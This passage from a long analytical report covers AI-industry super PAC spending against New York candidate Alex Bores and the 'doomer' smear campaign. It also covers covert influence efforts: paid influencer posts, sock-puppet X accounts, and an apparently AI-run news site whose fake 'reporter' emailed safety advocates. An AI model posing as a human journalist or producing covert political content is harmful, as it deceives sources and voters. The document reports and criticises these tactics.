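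Less is known about the mailings' contents. Bores's campaign mocked the network for sending glossy leaflets full of grievances from "tech Twitter" to people who had never heard the word "doomer". It also said the network had tested phrases on Upper East Side Democrats such as "effective accelerationism", the name of a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. The campaign was trying to make its opponent look ridiculous, so it may have exaggerated. If its description is roughly right, the network was still testing arguments about AI and its critics on voters long after the ICE advertisement.

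The attacks may also have continued to link Bores to Bankman-Fried. On 20 March, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *The Industry That Shared SBF's Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name* that super PACs were tying Bores to the FTX founder's donor network. She may have been describing either new material or the December advertisement.

By June the network was also linking Bores to Anthropic. The Public First network, partly funded by Anthropic, was spending heavily to support him, and Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were trying to send him to Congress. Rival candidates repeated the charge in debates. Bores's campaign complained that the super PAC had spent millions accusing him of secretly working for the AI industry, so the charge probably appeared in paid advertising as well. The argument was awkward for a group whose own donors included OpenAI's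 president, but it could appeal to Democrats who distrusted all AI companies.

Think Big spent about half of its money in June. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online log of FEC filings, listed $4.06 million in Think Big spending against Bores as of 1 June. A few days later the log added $2.13 million from a single filing, almost all of it for television.

| Period | Main media | Spending against Bores | Subjects that can be identified |
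|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Online video | $118,350 | RAISE Act, effective altruists, Bankman-Fried |
| 23 January 2026 | Television and online | $326,003 | Palantir and ICE |
| Late January to March | Cable, online, mail, texts | About $2.0 million | Palantir employees' donations; possibly Bankman-Fried |
| April and May | Cable, online, mail, texts | About $1.6 million | None with confidence |
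| June, to the primary | Mostly television | About $4.1 million | Probably his support from Anthropic |

### How much went on each subject

These records do not allow a useful estimate of how much of the $8.16 million went to messages about AI or effective altruism. The December advertisement accounts for 1.5 per cent of the total and the January one for 4 per cent. The remaining $7.7 million or so cannot be matched to specific messages.

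FEC rules are the main obstacle to finding out what the advertisements said, because a super PAC has to report what kind of advertising it bought but not the content. A typical entry in Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), from February, lists $113,611 for "Digital Advertising / Production" opposing Bores. Think Big's filing of 10 June lists $244,444 for cable and streaming advertising, also without stating the subject. Researchers cannot infer the content from the firms that made the advertisements either, because Think Big reported paying one company, Lantern Production Consultants, for all of them.

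Google and Meta keep public archives of political advertisements that give a cost range for each one, which could help classify the online spending. The archives do not cover mail, text messages or television, where most of the June money went. A complete estimate would need copies of the mailers and a record of how often each television spot ran.

Anyone measuring the share of advertisements about AI would also have to decide how to classify the attacks over Anthropic. An advertisement saying that an AI company had bought Bores is about AI in one sense, but it gives voters no reason to oppose the RAISE Act. Counting such advertisements as AI messages could raise the AI share from tiny to large.

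The network's December advertisement against Bores mentioned AI, contrary to the claim by some of his supporters that its attacks never did. But Think Big set only a small online budget for its argument against the law, and its first known television message was about ICE.

### Whether the AI message failed

The network may have tested attacks about AI and Bankman-Fried, found that voters did not care, and switched to another subject. Bores's own account gives some support to this reading. He thought that attacks on his AI record helped him, and told an audience in November that he forwarded them to his constituents. The network might have responded by looking for an attack he would be less happy to share.

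But a campaign can drop a message that works because it has found one that works better. Suppose that two in every hundred viewers stopped supporting Bores after seeing the Bankman-Fried advertisement, and five in every hundred did after seeing the ICE advertisement. A strategist with limited airtime would run only the ICE advertisement, and an outsider could not tell from that choice whether the other had any effect. Vlasto's explanation was of this kind. He said that ICE was potent in a Democratic primary and did not say that the earlier attack had failed.

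The timing also favours the simpler account. Between the two advertisements, Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which left no decision in Albany to influence, and events in Minnesota made ICE a far more prominent issue. Either change would have been a reason to switch advertisements, even if the December one had worked well.

There are also signs that the network never meant to rely on AI as a subject. In the same week as the December attack, American Mission reported spending $235,000 on an advertisement supporting Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. Vlasto said it was meant as a contrast with Bores's policy, but it did not mention AI and came closest with a promise to promote "American technology investment here in Texas". The network spent twice as much on this advertisement as on the attack on the RAISE Act, before it could have learned much from how voters in New York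 reacted.

Before any of the advertisements appeared, Bores said, "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI." He expected the network to choose more prominent issues, as similar tech-industry groups had done in earlier races. The first advertisement did attack him on AI, but the network then changed the subject, a strategy evidently familiar enough for him to foresee without test results.

Think Big's polling could settle the matter if it compared the messages on similar groups of voters. Without those results, the advertisements count only slightly against the credibility explanation. If distrust of AI safety advocates had been Bores's greatest weakness among Manhattan Democrats, the network would probably have raised it first in its television advertisements. His links to the movement may still have lost him some votes. The order of the advertisements fits the interest explanation better,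 but a competent campaign funded by sincere believers would have chosen the same order.

The network also kept making the charge to journalists. Defending the ICE advertisement in a statement to City & State, Vlasto said Bores had written his AI legislation "to appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters". Reporters and politicians were still hearing about the movement behind Bores the same week that the network's television advertisements in Manhattan focused on deportations.

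## The case against "doomers" and effective altruists, and how much of it was true

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, was making a case similar to Vlasto's charge that Bores served a "doomer" movement before Leading the Future launched. The argument is that a few rich donors linked to effective altruism fund the campaign to regulate AI, that the campaign hides this and has frightened the public, and that lawmakers should therefore distrust the laws it supports. The campaign's critics were largely right about the donors and partly right about the concealment. They offered little evidence that donors had created the public's fear, and their conclusion about the laws does not follow.

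### How the argument spread

Sacks gave his view of the "doomer" debate in a widely discussed post on X in August 2025. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) summarised the post as an argument that humans were still in control of the technology. Two weeks later, Vlasto and Moffatt made their "vast force" statement to the Wall Street Journal and promised that their network would be "the counterforce going into next year". Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the Journal expected the group to agree with Sacks on most things.

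Other reporters were more specific about who the force was. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that one of the group's stated goals was to counter "doomer" voices in the technology world. The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) reported that the backers hoped to "quash a philosophical debate" about AI overpowering humanity, and that many of the pessimists had ties to effective altruism.

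In early November 2025, Sacks said on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. She had documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to Bankman-Fried and three other donors: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. She estimated that the four had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future.

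Leading the Future named Bores as its first target the same month. In an early 2026 interview for *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, Vlasto placed Bores in the "doomer" ecosystem and said the network's first advertisement was meant to frame him as an "outlier". By May his emphasis had shifted, and he told Nguyen (2026), in *AI tried to bury this politician*, that Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic", its investors, the effective altruist community and a network of fringe groups. He added that organisations thinking of endorsing Bores were "either foolish" or needed to search Google if they believed this would be a stand against billionaires.

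The network repeated the charge until the vote. In June it told Fortune (2026) that Bores was the only candidate who was bought and paid for. In a statement to The New Republic for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, it complained of five "dark-money super PACs" working for him and called any claim that it opposed regulation "flat wrong". The charges that Bores is a fanatic who fears AI and that he serves a company that builds it can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because Anthropic's founders promised to be more careful than their rivals and attracted investors who worry about AI.

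Columnists made similar attacks for other audiences. In Townhall's *The Left's Cult of 'Effective Altruism' Will Doom America's AI Future*, Gerard Scimeca, who chairs a free-market consumer group, told conservatives that the movement was "a cult of control" that would help China. He claimed that Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz had largely funded both the movement and Anthropic. FTX was an early investor in Anthropic, but FTX collapsed in 2022 and Anthropic has since raised far more from others. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacked Tarbell, a fellowship programme partly funded by Moskovitz that places reporters at outlets such as NBC News, Bloomberg and the Guardian to cover AI. Weiss-Blatt wrote for the technology site Techdirt, and in April 2026 her *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* criticised a documentary for giving Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading voice for the view that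 AI could kill everyone, the same standing as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

### Bores's donors

Campaigns must disclose their donors, so anyone can check what Vlasto said about Bores's support. Bores raised $2.2 million in the last quarter of 2025, more than three times as much as Lasher, according to Jewish Insider's *Pro-Israel candidates show strong fundraising in key races* (2026). About $420,000 of it (19 per cent) came from donors affiliated with AI safety groups, many of which grew out of effective altruism. Employees of major AI laboratories gave another $364,000 (17 per cent). Nearly two-thirds came from other donors.

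Federal law let one person give a candidate at most $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election, so at least 60 people must have given the $420,000. Moskovitz could not have funded much of Bores's own campaign.

City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12* (2026) found that almost half of Bores's money came from California and only 12 per cent from the district. Berkeley, a centre of AI safety research with about 122,000 residents, gave slightly more than all of Manhattan. Lasher had raised 68 per cent of his money in Manhattan, and his campaign manager joked that he would "get crushed in those Berkeley election districts". Bores's local share was low because he had raised so much elsewhere. His campaign pointed out that he had still raised more than $260,000 in the district, the second-highest sum of anyone then in the race.

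Part of the Californian money came through an open appeal. On 20 October 2025, the day Bores announced his candidacy, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* asked readers of forums popular with effective altruists to give him the legal maximum. It included a donation link that would let Bores know the money came from someone who cared about AI safety. It put his chance of winning at 20 per cent and estimated that each additional $85,000 donated on the first day would raise that by one percentage point. Its author had met Bores and predicted that large technology companies would spend millions against him. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on the appeal praised the "great EA-minded staff around him".

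Employees of rival companies also supported him. Transformer published these totals before the primary:

| Donors' employer | Contributions to Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56 | $186,000 |
| Google | 30 | $73,800 |
| OpenAI | 21 | $57,500 |
| Microsoft | 8 | $23,000 |
| Meta | 7 | $16,250 |

Anthropic's staff gave just over half of the $356,550. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, an analysis of FEC data, shows that he received more from the company's staff than any other candidate did. It also identifies donors at three groups close to effective altruism (Redwood Research, 80,000 Hours and the Alignment Research Center) and at Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which distributes Moskovitz's money. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main donor, so its reporters had no obvious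 reason to exaggerate findings that helped the foundation's critics.

Vlasto was therefore right that Bores had strong support among people who fear catastrophic AI, and that some of them had organised it. Bores said of the laboratory employees, "I think a lot of people in the industry want reasonable regulations." His spokeswoman, Alyssa Cass, said he was raising money "from ordinary Americans wherever he can get it" because the super PAC was spending $10 million against him. Gifts from Anthropic employees averaged about $3,300, so many of these donors were better off than "ordinary Americans" suggests.

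### Whether Anthropic bought him

The direct gifts were small compared with the outside spending. Super PACs that favour AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting Bores, according to Fortune (2026), more than twice what Think Big spent against him. Anthropic had given $20 million to the Public First network, and Anthropic employee Daniel Ziegler was the first donor to Dream NYC, another super PAC that backed Bores. Think Big's network therefore had good grounds for telling voters that people with ties to an AI company were spending heavily to elect him.

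The charge that Anthropic "bought" Bores implies that the money changed what he did, and the timing counts against this. The legislature passed the RAISE Act four months before he entered the race and eight months before Anthropic announced its gift. Like most political donors, his supporters gave to someone who already agreed with them. Fortune reported that Bores answered the charge by pointing to his record on AI safety legislation.

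Opponents also accused safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The suspicion is reasonable in general, because regulation can protect large companies when smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. But the RAISE Act places its heaviest duties on large developers, including Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and Meta can also afford to comply, so the accusation fits the act poorly.

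A better reason for concern is that a member of Congress who wins with $19 million of outside help will probably want it again at the next election. Bores's donors hoped for results. The October appeal suggested that he could one day secure $1 billion for AI safety in a federal budget, and estimated that his election would be worth around $50 million a year to technical safety research. Some of the people it addressed work in that field and could benefit from the money. They may be sincere about the danger, but like Leading the Future's donors, they also have an interest in the outcome.

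### A small circle of donors

Weiss-Blatt's claim that a few people provide much of the money for AI safety work is well supported. She attributes a total of $1 billion to four donors and names Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts the foundation's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. If it had given nothing else to the cause, the other three donors would have provided more than $660 million between them, which is hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy being the largest by far. Her figure probably covers a wider range of work than safety research.

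Neither sum measures spending on publicity. Roytburg reported that Open Philanthropy has funded technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks called the money "propaganda money" without separating publicity from technical research, such as work to make AI systems follow instructions reliably. The foundation told Roytburg that AI had "enormous potential" for science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", and said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on them.

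Weiss-Blatt describes the result as "top down", while Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". They could both be right, because hundreds of organisations can disagree and take no instructions from their funders, yet many would struggle if Moskovitz stopped giving. Dependence on one donor can also make people reluctant to criticise his views, even if he never asks them to keep quiet.

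Some of these donors also have a financial interest. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, according to the Inquirer, so they could gain if regulation hurt Anthropic's competitors, though they would lose if it hurt Anthropic. The complaint about concentrated funding applies more strongly to Leading the Future, whose super PACs got nearly all their disclosed money from four people.

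### What the advocates concealed

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* is Weiss-Blatt's strongest case that the movement concealed its priorities. She argues that effective altruists recruited people through charity for the global poor while the movement's core cared more about existential risk from AI. She quotes an influential member who advised a student in 2011 to talk about "lives saved" in public and let "hardcore members hear about x-risk". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI safety work, agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Sam Hilton, a former organiser in the movement, wrote in 2020 that he had seen this do harm, and suspected his own careers adviser of a hidden agenda to steer him towards AI.

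These quotations show that some influential members wanted to play down AI to attract recruits, though other people she quotes objected. The practice had little to do with the politics of 2025. By then safety advocates were loudly warning about AI, and Sacks complained that the public had heard too much from them.

Scimeca saw Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving as concealment, with the "same donors, same ideas, same funding strategy" behind the new name. The foundation may have wanted to drop a controversial name, but the change did little to hide the connection. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a safety research group, gives both names and lists other supporters, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Weiss-Blatt also mapped hundreds of organisations from the outside, which would hardly have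 been possible if they had all kept their funding secret.

Other parts of the movement are harder for outsiders to see. In 2023 Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and few voters would have known who paid their salaries. Even effective altruists had misconceptions about what the foundation funded, which *lukeprog's quick takes* set out to correct. The October appeal for Bores was public, but it described most other political opportunities for donors as too "sensitive" to discuss. FEC filings show a donor's name and employer but not whether the donor used the link for AI safety supporters, so Bores's campaign could know more about his support than voters could.

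Critics can cite the precedent of Protect Our Future, a 2022 super PAC funded almost entirely by Bankman-Fried. It promised to support Democrats who took a long view of issues such as pandemic preparedness. It spent between $24 million and $28 million, depending on the count, and backed 27 candidates in Democratic primaries. Between $7 million and $10 million went to Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist running for a new House seat in Oregon, who lost to Andrea Salinas. The super PAC also spent at least $2 million on Lucy McBath in Georgia and at least $1 million on Shontel Brown in Ohio. Both won, but they were already members of Congress.

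Bankman-Fried had a business reason to want allies in Washington because Congress was considering how to regulate cryptocurrency. By one count, 16 of the 27 candidates had expressed sympathy for cryptocurrency or held committee posts that mattered to the industry. The same may have been true of many other members of Congress. Protect Our Future denied serving his company. After FTX collapsed, it emerged that he had used customers' money for political donations. This history is a sound reason to ask what donors stand to gain when a super PAC on either side claims to act for humanity.

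The precedent applies much less to Bores. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried before Bores turned to AI in 2024, and there is no evidence that any of Bankman-Fried's money supported the RAISE Act. Like Flynn's supporters, Bores's worried about catastrophe and were willing to back a candidate far from home. But unlike Flynn, Bores had already won two elections in New York and passed a law.

### Whether donors manufactured public worry

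Sacks compared opinion in China and the United States as evidence that money had turned Americans against AI. In one survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent of Americans. But the two countries also differ in their news media, their government's control over public debate, and their experience of economic growth, any of which could affect opinion about AI. It would be more useful to compare the United States with other rich democracies where the same donors spend little, or to compare American opinion before and after a large increase in their spending.

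Donors do pay for messages meant to worry people. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had funded 30 projects to produce AI safety content by April 2026. Its application form mentioned a budget of $100,000 a month, the Inquirer reported. That is $1.2 million a year, which could draw attention to the subject online but seems too little to explain national opinion. Fellowships for reporters may matter more, because a newsroom with an extra journalist on the AI beat will probably publish more about AI. Showing that the fellowships changed public opinion would require evidence of what those reporters wrote and how readers responded.

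What the public worries about also counts against Sacks. Adelstein observed that most people fear "cheating, bias, job loss", not the disasters that concern the billionaires. According to Axios, advocacy groups that urged Democrats in April 2026 to refuse Leading the Future's support likewise cited rising costs, harms to children, threats to jobs, deepfakes and the power of a few companies. If the donors had created the fear, more people would probably repeat the donors' message. The donors may still have increased existing fears.

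In Manhattan, the network itself helped make voters care about AI regulation. Cass told Nguyen that the campaign had expected to struggle to do this, until Leading the Future's advertising "made it top of mind". She had every reason to mock the other side, but her account fits the timing. Bores bought no advertising in New York before May 2026, by which time Think Big had been attacking him there for five months.

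### From the donors to the laws

Even if everything Weiss-Blatt says about the donors is true, a law they support could still be a good one. As Adelstein told Roytburg, a worry is no less reasonable because rich people share it. A legislator who learns that one foundation paid for most of the research behind a bill should look for other research and ask experts who do not depend on that foundation, then judge the bill by what it requires.

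The RAISE Act's main duties are simple enough to judge on their merits. One can object that the thresholds are arbitrary, that the reports will be useless, or that Congress should write the rules. Effective altruists' recruiting methods have no bearing on any of these objections. Bores (2026) defended the law on its merits a week before the primary, calling its requirements "the kind of basic transparency that most industries take for granted".

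Knowing who the donors are is more useful when outsiders must take an advocate's word for something, such as how likely a disaster is. The October appeal estimated that electing Bores would reduce existential risk by about one part in five thousand. Its author multiplied several personal guesses to get this figure, including that wise government decisions would lower the risk by five percentage points, and invited readers to substitute their own numbers. A sceptic could use much lower numbers and conclude that the donation was a waste of money. The case for the RAISE Act does not depend on any such estimate, since publishing safety plans could be worthwhile even if the chance of catastrophe were far smaller.

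### Lost trust, or a wish to destroy it

Most of what Sacks, Vlasto and the columnists said is evidence that they wanted people to distrust AI safety advocates, but it is little evidence of whether people did. Vlasto said openly that he hoped to make Bores look like an outlier, which he would not have needed to do if voters already saw Bores that way.

There are some signs of a real loss of trust. Weiss-Blatt writes that public opinion of effective altruism has declined because of Bankman-Fried's fraud, which is plausible, though she cites no measurement of it. The complaints she quotes from members are better evidence, because these members had supported the movement and had no AI company to protect. But they objected to how it recruited people and set its priorities, and do not appear to have turned against AI regulation as a result. Weiss-Blatt herself is closer to the kind of critic the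 credibility explanation predicts, since she is a researcher, not an AI investor, and objects to the advocates' methods as well as their policies. Although she supplied Sacks with an argument, Leading the Future's money came from investors and an OpenAI executive.

The network attacked Bores but not Lasher, the other supporter of the RAISE Act in the race, who had few donors in Berkeley. This is weak evidence that Bores's donors provoked the attacks, because the network had a reason to prefer the law's author as a target whoever his donors were. When it named Bores in November 2025, it cited the RAISE Act, and his campaign did not report its first donors to the FEC until January.

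Bores's campaign claimed that the attacks had backfired. Nguyen reported in May that the campaign's internal polling found that voters who had received negative information about him were more inclined to vote for him. Campaigns tend to release only favorable polls, and this one did not separate the charge about "doomers" from the advertisements about ICE.

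## Paid influencers, false accounts and an automated news site

Vlasto and his colleagues attacked "doomers" under their own names. Between April and June 2026, three investigations also linked their network to messages that hid their source: paid posts by lifestyle influencers, articles on a news site run by AI, and accounts on X that mocked or impersonated AI critics.

Most of the reporting came from Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, and Tyler Johnston, executive director of the Midas Project, which Tom's Hardware describes as an AI safety nonprofit. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston says the network had also targeted him personally through an anonymous account, so he was a party to the dispute as well as an investigator. But much of his evidence came from public web pages and code, which others could check.

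### Paid influencers

In October 2025 the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal regulation of AI in place of state laws, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Lorenz reported in Wired in May 2026 that some of its later advertising went through influencers. She found out because the campaign offered her money to post about the dangers of Chinese AI. Her report also drew on an employee of the marketing agency SM4 and several influencers who had received offers.

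The campaign had two phases, according to *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a summary of her report by the Russian news outlet The Insider. In the first, lifestyle influencers praised American technology. Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted on 1 April that investing in it would keep the country ahead in innovation and create jobs. She labelled the post an advertisement but did not say who had paid for it. When The Insider later checked the post, it had a new line saying she was proud to work with Build American AI.

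In the second phase, agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China. In a sample script, the speaker said she had just learned that China was trying hard to overtake the United States in AI, and worried that China might get her children's personal data and take American jobs. The script ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!", according to *The Influence Machine*, a blog post about the campaign. The SM4 employee told Lorenz that the aim was to shift public debate subtly.

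The agencies wanted influencers whose followers leaned left. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, quotes the description of the target audience as "left-leaning female lifestyle and family". It adds that a Republican operative answered Lorenz's request for comment. Leading the Future already made the argument about China openly, but the first version of Strahle's post concealed that a political group had paid for it.

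This investigation has the best-documented link to the network of the three. Strahle's edited post names Build American AI, which had received $500,000 from Leading the Future. Her follower count is weak evidence of how many people saw the post or changed their minds.

OpenAI told Wired that it had no corporate affiliation with either group and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". Palantir also denied funding them. Both statements are consistent with the FEC filings. In June OpenAI added that it did not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, reported that Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, had referred to OpenAI as a funder that month in a text message to a Transformer reporter. OpenAI denied this. Leamer may have been speaking loosely about the Brockmans' money, or he may have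 known of a gift that no public filing discloses.

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 right-wing influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, apparently through the marketing company Urban Legend. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", and others defended selling Nvidia's chips to China. Only one post both disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other clients could have paid for the other posts, and the mix of messages suggests that they paid for some. Build American AI was paying influencers to warn about Chinese AI, so it had little reason to pay others to defend selling China the chips to build it.

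Build American AI also used ordinary paid advertising to recruit most of the more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters it has boasted of. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* estimated from Google and Meta data that the advertisements had received 10 to 12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000 by the beginning of March 2026, or roughly a dollar per supporter. Many campaigns build lists like this, and the people on them presumably agreed with the message enough to sign up, but a legislator who hears the total should know how they were recruited.

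### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen, who wanted a comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a publication called The Wire by Acutus. Chen wrote from a generic address and would accept only written answers. Calvin sent the email to Johnston, who found no sign that the publication had a reporter of that name. Chen had also written in February to PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says he asked the group to respond to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

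The site had launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months, with no bylines or named editors. Johnston ran all of them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram classified 69 per cent as entirely AI-generated, 28 per cent as partly AI-generated, and three articles as written by humans.

The site's own code is stronger evidence than the detectors, which can be wrong. Any visitor's browser received the code for the site's editing tool, which had a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. A public database showed how the site had checked each article. Typically, someone pressed publish about ten seconds after dealing with the last correction. The site published 42 articles that its automated reviewer had marked as needing revision. Chen was almost certainly a program. Joseph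 Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave the site an interview and afterwards described it as the work of "a number of independent journalists".

Fourteen of the articles, about 15 per cent, were about AI. They criticised Anthropic and state regulation, and blamed the rhetoric of journalists and activists for violence against OpenAI. One attacked John Sherman, a broadcaster and AI safety advocate who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. His remark was real and a fair subject for criticism, but the article also named the clients of his video production firm and said the site had asked each of them whether they would continue working with him. Those enquiries could have cost him business even if nobody else read the article.

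Johnston traced the site to Leading the Future in several steps, some better supported than others. He inferred that Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, ran it. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and the firm's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. One article quoted Hynes as an expert, and many others favoured industries on his firm's client list.

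Novus names the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client. Zac Moffatt, who co-leads Leading the Future, founded the firm. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes a wider network of the firm's former staff who campaign against AI laws. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* looks at similar ties through the Digital First Project, which Leamer also ran.

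These connections do not prove that Leading the Future ordered any of the articles, and Futurism called the evidence "not a smoking gun". Targeted Victory and Novus both have other clients, which would explain why most of the site's articles covered subjects such as drug prices, cryptocurrency and Senate races.

In its reply, Leading the Future confirmed part of what Johnston had inferred, that a company working for it had used Acutus. The group said it had not known about the site until his article appeared and that its organisation did not use it, but that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge". It said it had ended the vendor's contract. Whether anyone at Leading the Future knew is still unproven. The network pays for its work through layers of contractors, which makes its claim of ignorance plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

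Johnston also suggested that the site might have run on OpenAI's models, which the company does not allow customers to use for political campaigning.

Few people seem to have read the site. Apart from the four posts on X, Johnston found almost no mention of it in Google searches. Its operators offered the articles free to other publishers and made the text easy for AI companies' programs to collect. Some of its claims may therefore have reached people through chatbots, an audience that would be much harder to count. In August, Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) found that the site was still online but had published nothing new since Johnston exposed it.

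### "Jonathan Doomer"

*A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* (Lorenz and Johnston, June 2026) examined accounts on X that appeared to take opposite sides on AI. A sock puppet is an account that someone runs under a false identity, often to make an opinion look more common than it is. The account "Doomers are dumb" appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed to incorporate in Nevada. At first it posted ordinary jokes. In October, around the time the nonprofit began campaigning publicly, it started posting about AI on the same day as "Jonathan Doomer", a persona who claimed to have quit his job to warn people about the technology. "Doomers are dumb" also started arguing with him that month.

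Some of his posts were violent. One responded to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". He posted it two weeks before an attack on property belonging to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Lorenz and Johnston point out that people associated with the super PAC blamed such inflammatory language for the attacks on Altman. Other posts claimed that AI would cause an apocalypse within 12 months, or called AI's supporters drones.

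Jonathan Doomer also boasted of sending dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems. This reads like a joke, and Lorenz and Johnston say the accounts were parodying the network's opponents. But he presented himself as a real critic, without the disclosure that parody accounts normally give.

The timing suggests that one person or team ran both accounts, since two strangers are unlikely to take up AI on the same day and immediately start arguing about it. It is weaker evidence that Build American AI was responsible. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* reports that affiliates of Leading the Future, including Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon, did almost all the sharing of the accounts' content. That content included memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome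 to mock the industry's critics. However, sharing a post does not show who wrote it, and the Tech Oversight Project opposes the network.

Build American AI's own response is better evidence of a link, because the organisation said that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy. If it had nothing to do with them, it could have said so. The response does not establish who wrote the posts, who approved them or whether anyone senior saw the picture of the rifle. In July, Politico described Jonathan Doomer as a "strawman for the arguments LTF [Leading the Future] felt the other side was making".

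Like the network's open attacks on "doomers", the invented extremist Jonathan Doomer is evidence of an attempt to lower the standing of AI safety advocates, but does not show that the attempt worked. If the network's own affiliates did almost all the sharing, few people outside the argument over AI can have seen the posts, and many who did may have realised they were a joke. Showing an effect would require evidence that people took Doomer for a real critic and thought less of AI safety advocates as a result.

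The account is also little evidence of how much the public trusted those advocates beforehand, because political campaigns often attack opponents who are already unpopular, and a false account costs almost nothing to run. The invention doesn't show that real extremists were hard to find either, since someone attacked Altman's property and Sherman talked about burning data centres.

People who wanted to protect their investments had an obvious reason to make their critics look dangerous. They may also have been sincere, since Politico's description implies that the network thought the caricature was close to what its opponents believed. The accounts are the biggest problem for the explanation that safety advocates lost trust because of violent posts, since at least one of the violent voices on the safety side in 2025 and 2026 was a fake, apparently connected with the industry's campaign. Anyone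 who cites such posts as the reason would first have to find out who wrote them.

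## The rival network funded by Anthropic and AI safety donors

Most of the outside money that supported Bores came from the Public First network, which Brad Carson and Chris Stewart launched in November 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic was the network's largest known donor, and reporters usually described it as Anthropic's network, but the company barred it from spending the gifts on elections. Most of the people who paid for the advertisements are still unknown.

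### Structure and aims

The nonprofit Public First Action raises most of the money and passes some of it to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First collects donations for both. Carson leads the Democratic committee and Stewart leads the Republican one, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Leading the Future's money moved in the opposite direction, from a super PAC that named its donors to a nonprofit.

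When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to the network, it listed the network's aims, including openness from frontier developers about how they manage risks, export controls on advanced AI chips, and rules aimed at the nearest dangers, which it named as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The network also wants a federal framework, and opposes preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Carson has said that if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach", preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order", according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Both networks therefore accept a national law in principle, but they disagree about how strict it should be and whether states may make their own rules until Congress acts.

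### Anthropic's gift and its conditions

Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily. It mentioned no limit on using the money in elections, and journalists assumed there was none. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reported the gift for Bloomberg. Eight days later, Bellan's (2026) *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC* described the network's first support for Bores.

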